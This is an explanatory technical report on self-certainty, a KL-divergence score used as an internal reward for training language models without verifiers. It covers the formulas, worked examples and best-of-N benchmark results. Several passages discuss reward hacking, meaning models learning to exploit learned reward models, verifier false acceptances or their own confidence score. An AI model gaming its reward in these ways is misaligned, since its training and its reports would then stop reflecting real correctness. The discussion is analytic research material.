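# Self-certainty as a reward: training language models on the divergence of their next-token distributions from uniform

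## What problem is a reward without a verifier meant to solve?

Self-certainty is a score for text that a language model has written. It measures how strongly the model favoured some continuations over others at each step, and computing it does not require knowing whether the text is correct. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used the score to train models, a method they named Intuitor. They had a model write several solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems, then made the solutions with higher self-certainty more likely, without using the correct answers. Training on such problems normally depends on a verifier, an outside check that separates right answers from wrong ones. Intuitor is one of several recent attempts to train without one.

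### Next-token distributions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary, $V$, is the set of all tokens it can produce, often more than 100,000. Given a prompt and any text that already follows it, the model computes a probability for every token in $V$ as the next one. These probabilities sum to one and form the next-token distribution. A model might put 0.95 on "Paris" after "The capital of France is" and spread the rest over the other tokens, whereas several tokens would share the probability after "My favourite colour is".

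To produce a response, a program draws one token at random according to this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next distribution. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end. The draws are random, so the same query can lead to many different responses. The probability of a response $o$ to a query $q$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. It is written $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.

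Entropy puts a number on how spread out a distribution is. For a next-token distribution $p$,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v)\,\log p(v).$$

With a two-token vocabulary and natural logarithms, an even split has an entropy of 0.69, a split of 0.9 to 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33, and a distribution with all its probability on one token has an entropy of zero. For a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the maximum is $\log |V|$, which only the uniform distribution reaches, because it gives every token the same probability. In this report, "token entropy" always means the entropy of a single next-token distribution, which measures the model's uncertainty about one token.

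### Rewarding a response

A reward is a number attached to a finished response. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a procedure scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights to make responses with better scores than usual more probable and the others less probable. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, describes this in the field's standard terms, where each token is an action that adds that token to the text.

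Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that the source of the reward and the algorithm that uses it are separate choices. The algorithm needs a number for each response and works the same way wherever that number comes from. Zhao and colleagues could therefore take an existing algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and change only the reward.

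For some years, the reward usually came from human preferences. People compared pairs of responses, and developers trained a second model to predict which one people would prefer, then used its predictions as the reward. This takes a lot of human labour, and the language model being trained can learn to exploit the second model's errors. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the second model with a program. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a training recipe for open language models.

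Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, with the final answer in a box. The model writes out its reasoning and puts 5050 in the box. The verifier extracts the boxed answer, compares it with a stored answer and returns a reward of 1. If the model had answered 5000, the reward would be 0. The reasoning does not affect the reward. A practical verifier must also recognise the same answer in different notations. The verifier in *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model of that name, therefore normalises both answers before comparing them, partly with a library for symbolic algebra.

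Code needs a different check, since two correct programs may have almost no lines in common. The verifier instead runs unit tests, which compare the program's outputs with known correct ones. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list. The program should return 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 4 for [5, 5, 4]. In *Magistral*, the verifier picks 20 tests per problem, allows four seconds and 300 megabytes of memory for each, and gives the reward for correctness only if the program passes them all.

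In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a base model (one trained only to predict text) with simple rewards for correct answers and for keeping to a format. They skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen language models exploit them in large training runs.

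### What a verifier costs

Each task needs its own target to score responses against. For mathematics, somebody with the expertise has to supply the answer. For code, somebody has to write a test suite and provide an environment for running unknown programs. The verifiable training set in *Tulu 3* holds about 30,000 prompts, half of them from two existing collections of mathematics problems, and each prompt comes with an answer or a checking function. Yang and colleagues stress that each new problem still needs a new target, even though a program can score any number of responses to an old one automatically. Targets are harder to get for harder problems, because fewer people can supply the answers.

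Software work outside programming contests is harder to verify. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* that comprehensive test suites are rarely available when a model debugs a program or adds a feature to a large code base. Running the tests also takes time. Guo and colleagues held back from large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering for that reason, and their model improved little over its predecessor on those tasks.

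A verifier can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. For example, a checker that compares text character by character will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. In one audit, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. Unit tests tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list. A program that sorts the list and returns the second entry from the top will pass if no test list repeats its largest number, but it will wrongly return 5 for the list 5, 5, 4. In 28.5% of tasks in a sample of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

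Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of verifier error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, but wrong acceptances that the model can learn to trigger may stall or ruin training, sometimes even when they are rare at the start. A verifier is therefore an imperfect baseline for judging rewards that don't use one. In mathematics it is a fairly good baseline, since at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct.

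For other tasks, nobody knows how to write the check. An essay has no answer key, and several different essays may be good. Open-ended questions have the same problem, as do long tasks whose success depends on context or later consequences. Guo and colleagues could not build a dependable reward for some tasks, including writing, so they used human annotation for those and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

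Zhao and colleagues also give a longer-term motive. Models may come to do work that people find hard to evaluate, which would leave training methods that depend on human answers with nothing to train on. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that reliable correct answers become harder to obtain at any price as models approach or pass human expertise in a specialised field. Yang and colleagues add that evaluators may already need a model's help to find errors in work at the edge of their competence.

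Zhao and colleagues trained mainly on MATH, a collection with 7,500 training problems whose answers are all known, and withheld the answers from the training. They needed known answers to measure whether the method worked. Extending their results to problems that people cannot solve is an extrapolation, and it is hard to test. Where people cannot check the work, they also cannot easily check whether the replacement reward still favours good work.

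### Reinforcement learning from internal feedback

Reinforcement learning from internal feedback (RLIF) takes the reward from the model itself. *No Free Lunch* (2025), a critical study of the approach, defines it by its sole reliance on signals derived from the model, with no external reward. People still supply the questions; they no longer supply the answers. Zhao and colleagues write the objective as

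$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta(q)}\Big[\,u(q,o) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(o \mid q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o \mid q)\big]\Big].$$

Here $u(q,o)$ is the internal score of response $o$ to query $q$, computed from the model's outputs or probabilities, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over responses the model samples. Training adjusts the weights to maximize this average score minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, here the model before training.

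The charge is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions $a$ and $b$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b) = \sum_v a(v)\,\log\frac{a(v)}{b(v)}.$$

$\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)$ is the average, weighted by the probabilities in $a$, of the logarithm of each outcome's probability in $a$ divided by its probability in $b$. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the two distributions. If $a$ splits evenly between two tokens and $b$ splits 0.9 to 0.1, then $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)$ is 0.51 and $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,a)$ is 0.37. The order matters in the definition of self-certainty.

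In the objective, the outcomes are whole responses. A response that is now four times as probable as under the reference model enters the average as $\log 4$, about 1.39. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes such changes, and the whole term is called the KL penalty. The penalty is useful even with a verifier. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, a lower $\beta$ let the model drift further from its starting point, and its average score across all benchmarks typically fell as it drifted.

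The RLVR objective in *Tulu 3* has the same form, with a verifier's score in place of $u(q,o)$. The *Tulu 3* experiments set that score to 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. RLIF replaces just this score, which was the only term that referred to correctness. The new score depends on the model, and the remaining penalty depends on the model and its reference copy.

The names in this literature vary. He and colleagues use the term "unsupervised RLVR", under which they also include rewards from outside the model that need no human labels, such as a reward for correctly predicting the next token in ordinary text.

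### Certainty and agreement

He and colleagues sort internal rewards into two families. Certainty-based rewards look at the probabilities behind a single response. The plainest example is an entropy reward: compute the token entropy at every position, average over the response, and put a minus sign in front,

$$u(q,o) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response and $p_t$ the next-token distribution at position $t$. The reward is highest when the model was nearly sure of each token. Self-certainty belongs to this family too, and measures how far each distribution lies from the uniform one.

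Ensemble-based rewards depend on agreement among several responses to the same prompt. Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), an early example, rewards the responses that give the most common answer. Suppose the model writes eight solutions, of which five end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. The five that end in 12 receive a reward of 1 and the others 0. If the right answer is 15, TTRL rewards five wrong solutions and neither of the correct ones.

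Majority-vote rewards are nevertheless correct more often than the majority answers they are based on. When a model can't solve a problem, its wrong answers tend to differ from one another. The most common answer may then get only two votes out of eight, and the other six wrong solutions correctly receive no reward, even though the most common answer is also wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement from the start of TTRL training, when the majority answer was correct for only 37% of problems but 92% of the individual rewards matched those of a perfect verifier.

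*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) notes that voting in TTRL requires enough responses with a final answer that a program can extract. Voting suits mathematics, where the answer is often one number. It is harder to apply to programs, because two that behave identically may look different, and it is unclear what agreement between essays would mean. A certainty-based reward doesn't need an extractable answer, because the model produces next-token distributions for every response, whatever the task. This generality is a large part of self-certainty's appeal.

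A reward based on a model's confidence does not directly measure correctness, because a model can be sure of a false statement. Yang and colleagues caution that neither low token entropy nor a high probability for the whole response amounts to a probability of being correct, unless someone has separately established the connection. Zhao and colleagues call finding internal signals that correlate with quality the key challenge of RLIF, so the case for training on self-certainty has to begin with a reason why confidence should track correctness.

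Even if a model's confidence correlates well with correctness, the correlation might not hold once confidence becomes the reward. Researchers measure the correlation on responses from a model that has not been trained to raise its confidence, and training then changes the weights to raise it. The most damaging verifier errors in Gupta and Joshi's review were those that a model could learn to trigger. RLIF may be open to the same problem, because the model's own weights produce every probability that enters its reward.

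## How is self-certainty computed, and how does it differ from entropy?

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) introduced self-certainty in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* as a way to pick the best of several responses without running a separate model to score them. Their reference point is the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary $V$ a probability of $1/|V|$, and which they treat as maximum uncertainty.

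### The formula

Let $p_j$ be the probability of token $j$ at some position in the response. Putting $U$ first and $p$ second in the KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p) = \sum_{j}\frac{1}{|V|}\log\frac{1/|V|}{p_j} = -\log|V| - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j}\log p_j.$$

The sum gives equal weight to every token in the vocabulary, including the many that the model would almost never produce. The result is the logarithm of the ratio of $1/|V|$ to the geometric mean of all the probabilities. It is zero for the uniform distribution. At a score of 2, the geometric mean is about one-seventh of $1/|V|$.

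The self-certainty of a response $o$ to a query $q$ is the mean over its $T$ positions:

$$\text{Self-certainty}(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t).$$

This takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes every $p_t$ to write the response. Dividing by $T$ stops a long response from scoring higher just because it has more positions.

The self-certainty score at a position doesn't depend on which token the program draws there. If the program draws a token with a probability of 0.0001, the average log-probability of the drawn tokens, an older measure of confidence, drops sharply, but self-certainty at that position stays the same. The draw affects the overall score only by changing the distributions at later positions.

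Kang and colleagues also give a version that omits the term $-\log|V|$, leaving the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the model's next-token distribution. This version ranks a model's responses in the same order, but its values are higher by $\log|V|$, or about 11.8 for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

### Swapping the arguments

With $p$ first and $U$ second, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U) = \sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{1/|V|} = \sum_j p_j\log p_j + \log|V|\sum_j p_j = \log|V| - H(p).$$

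The last step holds because the probabilities sum to one. Since $\log|V|$ is the same at every position of every response, a reward of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U)$ equals negative entropy plus a constant, which doesn't affect how responses compare.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) derive the same identity in *Learning While Staying Curious* for the opposite purpose. They want to keep a model's token entropy up during training on worked solutions, which tends to make the model overconfident. The identity shows that an entropy bonus pulls every next-token distribution towards the uniform one, which explains why simply adding such a bonus works badly. When the bonus was too large, some distributions became nearly uniform and training became unstable.

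Self-certainty and an entropy reward both use the KL divergence between the model's next-token distribution $p$ and the uniform distribution $U$, but with the arguments in opposite order. The first argument supplies the weights. In the entropy reward, which uses $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U)$, each token is weighted by its own probability, so a token that the model almost never produces has almost no influence. In self-certainty, which uses $\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p)$, that token has as much weight as the most likely one, and its log-probability is a large negative number.

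The Intuitor paper (Zhao et al.) describes its entropy reward as negative entropy, but the printed formula equals positive entropy divided by $|V|$. The sign looks like a misprint, since the model trained with this reward ended up repeating a single character, as one would expect from rewarding low entropy. The division by $|V|$ is harmless because the training algorithm rescales the rewards.

### A four-token example

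Take a vocabulary of four tokens and two next-token distributions, with natural logarithms throughout:

- A = (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01)
- B = (0.6, 0.3998, 0.0001, 0.0001)

In A, the model is nearly sure of one token. In B, it is close to undecided between two. The self-certainty of A is

$$-\log 4 - \tfrac{1}{4}(\log 0.97 + 3\log 0.01) = -1.386 + 3.461 = 2.075,$$

and that of B is

$$-\log 4 - \tfrac{1}{4}(\log 0.6 + \log 0.3998 + 2\log 0.0001) = -1.386 + 4.962 = 3.576.$$

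The table also shows the entropy, the divergence in the other direction, and the sum of the squared probabilities, another measure of confidence that Kang and colleagues tried.

| | Uniform | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, $H(p)$ | 1.39 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U)$ | 0 | 1.22 | 0.71 |
| Sum of squared probabilities | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Self-certainty, $\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p)$ | 0 | 2.08 | 3.58 |

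By every other measure in the table, A is the more confident distribution, but self-certainty is much higher for B. Nearly all of B's score comes from its last two tokens, which each have a log-probability of −9.2, compared with −4.6 for each unlikely token in A. The split of probability between B's two leading tokens has little effect on its score. If each had a probability of 0.4999, the entropy would rise to 0.70, close to the maximum for a choice between two tokens, while self-certainty would only fall from 3.58 to 3.57.

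Kang and colleagues explain the score by saying that a distribution far from uniform is "more peaked" and so more certain. That explanation fits entropy better, since distribution A has the higher peak but the lower self-certainty. Self-certainty measures how little probability the model gives to the typical token in its vocabulary, so it can be high even when the model splits most of the probability among a few tokens.

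Whether this is a weakness depends on the tokens. If B's leading tokens are "so" and "hence", the model's indecision is unrelated to its mathematics, and an entropy reward would penalise it for having two ways to phrase the same step. If they are the digits 5 and 6, the indecision may be the most important fact about the response, and self-certainty would barely reflect it. Neither measure can distinguish these cases, because neither takes into account what the tokens mean.

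### Full-sized vocabularies

The effect is much stronger with a real vocabulary. Suppose two of 128,000 tokens each have a probability of almost 0.5, and the model then shifts them to about 0.99 and 0.01 without changing the probability of any other token. Entropy falls from about 0.69 to 0.06, but self-certainty rises by only 0.00003, because it weights all 128,000 tokens equally and only two of them changed.

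Suppose instead that the two leading tokens stay tied while the probability of each other token falls by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. If the other tokens had almost no probability to begin with, entropy and the sampled text barely change, but self-certainty rises by about 1.

In practice the two measures often move together, because when one token gains probability, all the others usually lose some. If a leading token rises from 0.5 to 0.99 and the other tokens keep their proportions, each of them becomes 50 times less likely. Self-certainty then rises by about $\log 50$, or 3.9, and entropy falls. The measures stop moving together when the split of probability among the leading tokens changes separately from the probabilities of the many very unlikely tokens in the tail.

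Real scores depend heavily on the tail. Kang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and its responses to a set of fairly hard mathematics problems mostly scored between 10 and 20. If the leading token had a probability of 0.97 and all the others shared the rest evenly, the score would be only 3.5. To reach 17 with an even tail, the leading token would need a probability of about 0.99999996. Scores this high more plausibly come from an uneven tail, in which most tokens have far less than an even share of the probability left over by the leading tokens. At a score of 17, the geometric mean of the probabilities is about $3 \times 10^{-13}$.

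The uniform distribution $U$ gives every token equal weight, including the many that are irrelevant to the problem. Kang and colleagues tried replacing $U$ with the frequencies of tokens in the model's own responses to the MATH training problems. When they used the score to choose among 64 responses, the replacement made little difference on the MATH test problems, but accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, fell from 88.55% to 86.35%. They attribute the drop to the change of data and recommend keeping the uniform distribution. This choice determines what the score measures, but they ran the comparison only once, on one model, so it provides only modest support for their recommendation.

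### Ranges and gradients

Token entropy lies between 0 and $\log|V|$, so a reward equal to negative entropy can't exceed zero. A model that already puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step can gain almost nothing more from it. Self-certainty has a minimum of zero and no upper limit, because $-\log p_j$ grows without bound as $p_j$ approaches zero. But in a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, lowering one token's probability to $10^{-40}$ adds at most 92/128,000, or about 0.0007, so a large increase requires much of the vocabulary to become less likely.

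Gradients show how each measure responds to small changes. Before it produces probabilities, the model computes a number called a logit for each token, here $z_j$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Since $\log p_j = z_j - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, self-certainty at one position becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p) = \log\sum_k e^{z_k} - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_k z_k - \log|V|.$$

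When one token dominates, the first term is close to that token's logit. The score is then roughly the gap between the top logit and the average logit, minus a constant. Differentiating with respect to $z_j$ gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \frac{1}{|V|}.$$

For negative entropy, $\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, the derivation uses $\partial p_k/\partial z_j = p_k(\delta_{jk} - p_j)$, where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise:

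$$\frac{\partial(-H)}{\partial z_j} = \sum_k(\log p_k + 1)\,p_k(\delta_{jk} - p_j) = p_j(\log p_j + H).$$

The next table shows the values of both formulas for A, B and a nearly one-hot distribution, which has almost all its probability on one token.

| Distribution | Gradient of self-certainty | Gradient of negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.72, −0.24, −0.24, −0.24) | (0.13, −0.04, −0.04, −0.04) |
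| B | (0.35, 0.15, −0.25, −0.25) | (0.10, −0.10, −0.001, −0.001) |
| (0.9997, 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001) | (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) | (0.003, −0.001, −0.001, −0.001) |

At B, a step along the entropy gradient raises the logit of one leading token, lowers that of the other, and barely changes those of the unlikely tokens, whereas a step along the self-certainty gradient raises both leading logits and lowers the unlikely ones. Near a one-hot distribution, the entropy gradient vanishes because $\log p_j + H$ goes to zero for the most likely token and $p_j\log p_j$ goes to zero for the rest. The self-certainty gradient approaches $1 - 1/|V|$ for the most likely token and $-1/|V|$ for each of the others, so self-certainty keeps increasing as the gap between their logits widens.

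These gradients act directly only if training maximises the score itself. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Intuitor uses the score only as a reward for finished responses, so the table does not describe its updates.

Kang and colleagues use the self-certainty gradient to answer a related question: what happens to the score when ordinary training makes some target token $y$ more likely? A small step that increases $\log p_y$ changes each logit $z_k$ in proportion to $\delta_{ky} - p_k$. Multiplying by the self-certainty gradient and summing over the vocabulary gives a change in proportion to

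$$p_y - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

Self-certainty rises if the target token's probability exceeds the sum of squared probabilities, and falls if it is below that sum. For B the sum is 0.52, so making the leading token (0.6) more likely raises self-certainty, while making the runner-up (0.3998) more likely lowers it at first. The most likely token's probability always exceeds this sum unless the distribution is already one-hot.

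Kang and colleagues conclude that training which favours desired tokens also tends to raise self-certainty, and they take this as support for the measure. The argument holds for tokens that the model already considers likely, but not for sampled tokens in general, since $\sum_k p_k^2$ is also the average probability of a token drawn from $p$. If training pushed up every sampled token equally, the first-order effect on self-certainty would average to zero, so any systematic rise has to come from which tokens the training favours.

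### Is self-certainty "mode-seeking"?

In one version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues call self-certainty "mode-seeking" and entropy "mode-covering". A mode is a peak of a distribution. The terms normally describe ways of fitting a distribution $p$ to a target with several peaks by minimising a KL divergence. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,p)$ is mode-covering, because the divergence becomes very large wherever the target has substantial probability and $p$ has almost none. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\text{target})$ is mode-seeking, because $p$ can fit one peak and miss the others without making the divergence large.

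The labels "mode-seeking" and "mode-covering" fit self-certainty poorly. The model's distribution is the second argument of the KL divergence, which is usually called the mode-covering direction. More importantly, the uniform distribution has no peaks, and training aims to move the model away from it.

Calling only one of the two measures mode-seeking is also misleading as a description of behaviour, because both favour the leading token. In B, the self-certainty and entropy gradients each widen the gap between the two leading logits by 0.20 per unit step. They differ in how they treat the other two tokens.

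### Computing the score

A program that follows the formula literally can give an infinite score when probabilities are very small. The smallest positive number in the 16-bit format float16 is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, far larger than the typical probability behind a score of 17. Such probabilities would round to zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. The form with logits avoids this because it never has to store a small probability, but rounding the logits still causes some error. In bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, and any error in a dominant top logit changes the score for that position by about the same amount.

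Many programs also create zero probabilities on purpose, to restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.self_certainty*, part of a library of uncertainty measures for language models, drops every token with a log-probability of minus infinity and uses the number of remaining tokens as the vocabulary size. This keeps the score finite, but it can change the score drastically if the program has already filtered the distribution. If a filter leaves only the two leading tokens of B, the score falls from 3.58 to 0.02, because the unlikely tokens no longer count. If only one token remains, the score is zero, the same as for a uniform distribution. A program should therefore compute self-certainty from the full distribution, before any filter. LM-Polygraph also reverses the sign, so that higher values mean more uncertainty.

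Self-certainty also depends on the temperature, a number $\tau$ by which programs often divide all the logits before applying the softmax. Wang and colleagues prove that entropy never falls as $\tau$ rises, since its derivative is the variance of the logits under $p$ divided by $\tau^3$. Self-certainty never rises with $\tau$, since its derivative is the plain average of the logits minus their average under $p$, divided by $\tau^2$, and the average under $p$ is at least as large. Raising the temperature can therefore only move both measures towards less confidence, but the effect on self-certainty can be surprisingly large. Kang and colleagues sampled responses at a temperature of 0.6. For a position where one token dominates, a score of 17 at temperature 1 would become about 36 if computed from logits divided by 0.6.

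The tail is a less obvious source of variation. Vocabularies often contain reserved tokens that never occur in the training text, as well as fragments of rare words or of scripts unrelated to the prompt. Each counts as much toward the score as a likely next token. During training, the gradient on an incorrect token's logit is proportional to that token's probability, so training has almost no direct effect on whether a particular token ends up at $10^{-12}$ or $10^{-15}$. A drop from the first value to the second across almost the whole vocabulary would add about 6.9 to the score. How low these probabilities go probably depends a good deal on a model's architecture and training settings, as well as on its confidence about the text.

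For this reason, scores from different models are not comparable. A model with a score of 17 is not necessarily more confident than one with a score of 14, even if both have the same vocabulary, because its unlikely logits may lie further below its top ones. If the vocabularies differ, the scores are also averages over different sets of tokens. Subtracting $\log|V|$ corrects for the number of tokens but not for which tokens they are or how their probabilities are spread. Scores for responses from one model, computed at the same temperature and over the same tokens, avoid these problems.

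## Does a higher self-certainty score mean a better answer?

Kang and colleagues designed self-certainty for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses to the same prompt and a rule picks one. If higher-scoring responses are more likely to be correct, picking the response with the highest score should give a correct answer more often than picking one at random.

### Choosing one response from many

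One study sampled 64 responses per problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and applied each selection rule to subsets of 4 to 64 responses. It compared self-certainty with four other measures of confidence: entropy, the exponential of entropy, the sum of squared probabilities, and perplexity, which falls as the average log-probability of the drawn tokens rises. The comparison used LiveBench-Math, whose problems were released after the model, so the answers are unlikely to have been in its training data. Only with self-certainty did accuracy keep improving up to 64 responses. With the other measures, it levelled off or fell after 16.

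The next table gives accuracies in percent on four benchmarks, with N = 32 for LiveBench-Math and N = 64 for the rest. In CRUXEval-O, the model predicts the output of short Python programs. The first row gives the accuracy from always choosing the first response with a readable answer, which amounts to a random choice.

| Selection rule | LiveBench-Math | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
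| First readable answer | 17.66 | 82.08 | 49.09 | 42.93 |
| Lowest perplexity | 18.32 | 87.81 | 51.96 | 45.10 |
| Highest self-certainty | 22.01 | 88.90 | 56.70 | 45.83 |
| Majority voting | 26.25 | 90.99 | 63.40 | 50.42 |
| Voting weighted by self-certainty rank | 26.69 | 90.95 | 64.10 | 50.85 |
| Outcome reward model | – | 89.91 | – | 39.62 |
| Process reward model | – | 95.15 | – | 48.61 |

Selecting responses by self-certainty beats choosing at random by 3 to 8 points on all four benchmarks. Every selection rule is applied to the same questions, so this gain must come from distinguishing better from worse responses to the same question. Majority voting scores higher than self-certainty on all four benchmarks and improves more with extra samples. On MATH, increasing the number of samples from N = 8 to N = 64 raises accuracy from 58.60% to 63.40% with voting and from 54.63% to 56.70% with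 self-certainty.

The outcome reward model scores the whole response, and the process reward model scores each step. The process model leads by a wide margin on GSM8K, but voting beats both models on CRUXEval-O, where the outcome model does worse than choosing a response at random. An oracle that always recognised a correct response would far outperform self-certainty and weighted voting, so the samples often contain correct answers that these methods fail to select.

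Self-certainty is most useful for writing code, where majority voting is hard to apply. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, using it to choose among Llama's programs raised accuracy from 18.14% for a single sample to 21.21% with 8 samples and 21.90% with 64. For the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 52.12% to 55.43% with 64 samples. Asking each model to pick the most consistent of eight programs gave 18.99% for Llama and 54.48% for Qwen.

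### Weighting the votes

Kang and colleagues combined voting with self-certainty by ranking the responses by score and giving the response at rank $r$

$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p$$

votes for its final answer. With $p = 0$ this is majority voting, and with a very large $p$ the top response always wins.

One example asks for the price of 16 glasses at \$5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. The correct answer is \$64. Six responses, ranked from highest to lowest self-certainty, gave 12.50, 64, 64, 50, 50 and 50. Choosing the response with the highest score gives 12.50, and majority voting gives 50. Weighting the votes by rank with $p = 1$ gives 6 votes to 12.50, 5 + 4 = 9 to 64, and 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 to 50, which selects the correct answer.

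Weighted voting raised average accuracy only slightly over the four benchmarks and two values of N, from 56.15% for unweighted voting to 56.51% with the best exponent. The choice of exponent matters, since $p = 2$ reduced accuracy on MATH to 60.02% at N = 64. The paper recommends tuning the exponent on a few hundred questions with known answers, which gives up part of the advantage of a score that can be computed without them.

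Other measures of confidence worked about as well as self-certainty for weighting votes. On the hardest MATH problems, unweighted voting reached 37.99% accuracy, compared with 39.43% when votes were weighted by self-certainty, 39.35% by the sum of squared probabilities and 39.12% by entropy, each with the better of two exponents. These figures come from a single trial, so they are weak evidence for ranking the three measures.

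When Kang and colleagues chose the answer whose responses had the highest *average* self-certainty, accuracy on MATH fell from 46.92% with 8 samples to 32.94% with 64, far below a random choice. A likely reason is that averaging removes the advantage of common answers. An answer given by 40 of 64 responses has 40 chances to supply the single highest score, but this doesn't help it when scores are averaged, and an answer that appears once can win with one unusually high score. Kang and colleagues warned about such "spuriously high" scores in an earlier version of the paper, and larger samples contain more of them.

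Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested confidence-weighted voting more widely, in 280 combinations of method, benchmark and model. None beat plain majority voting after a correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of the rest. Even if the plain vote had been wrong whenever the two differed, the average gain would have been about 0.8 points. The small improvement from ranking by self-certainty is within that limit.

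### Length and other surface features

A confidence measure can also depend on features of the text that have little to do with correctness. Kang and colleagues plotted each measure against response length on LiveBench-Math and found that all except self-certainty tended to be higher for longer responses. Perplexity also indicated high confidence for responses that never reached an answer, often because the model repeated itself, whereas self-certainty was low for these. This difference cannot explain the accuracies in the table, because the researchers removed responses without a readable answer before selecting.

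Besides length, the types of token in a response can also affect its score. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined four measures of certainty in five recent reasoning models and found higher average certainty for digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation than for ordinary words. Where a word spans several tokens, certainty was higher for the later pieces, since the first piece largely determines the rest. A response with more formulas and fewer explanations can therefore score higher without being more correct.

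Their version of self-certainty averages $-\log p_j$ over only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. This leaves out most of the tail that dominates the full score, so their results may not apply exactly to the full score.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Zhao and colleagues checked whether self-certainty still distinguished right answers from wrong ones after training. They used responses to MATH500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test set, from two models, one trained by Intuitor and the other by GRPO with a verifier. For each model, they plotted the self-certainty scores of correct and incorrect responses and compared the two groups with a Mann–Whitney U test.

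The test compares every correct response with every incorrect one. $U$ is the number of pairs in which the correct response has the higher score, with ties counting half. Dividing $U$ by the number of pairs gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct response outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 means the score carries no ranking information, and 1 means every correct response outscores every incorrect one. The p-value indicates how surprising the result would be if the two groups had the same distribution, and it depends heavily on the number of responses. The effect size $r$ measures how strongly the score separates the two groups.

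Both training methods raised self-certainty overall. The Intuitor model's scores separated correct from incorrect responses best, with the smallest p-value and the largest effect size. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had not learned to exploit the reward.

The result concerns ranking, not calibration. A calibrated model that is 80% confident in each of many answers gets about 80% of them right, but a self-certainty score of 17 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being correct. Adding 5 to every score would leave $U$ unchanged, even if a wrong answer then scored higher than right answers had before. Because training raised the scores overall, a threshold chosen before training could accept many more wrong answers afterwards.

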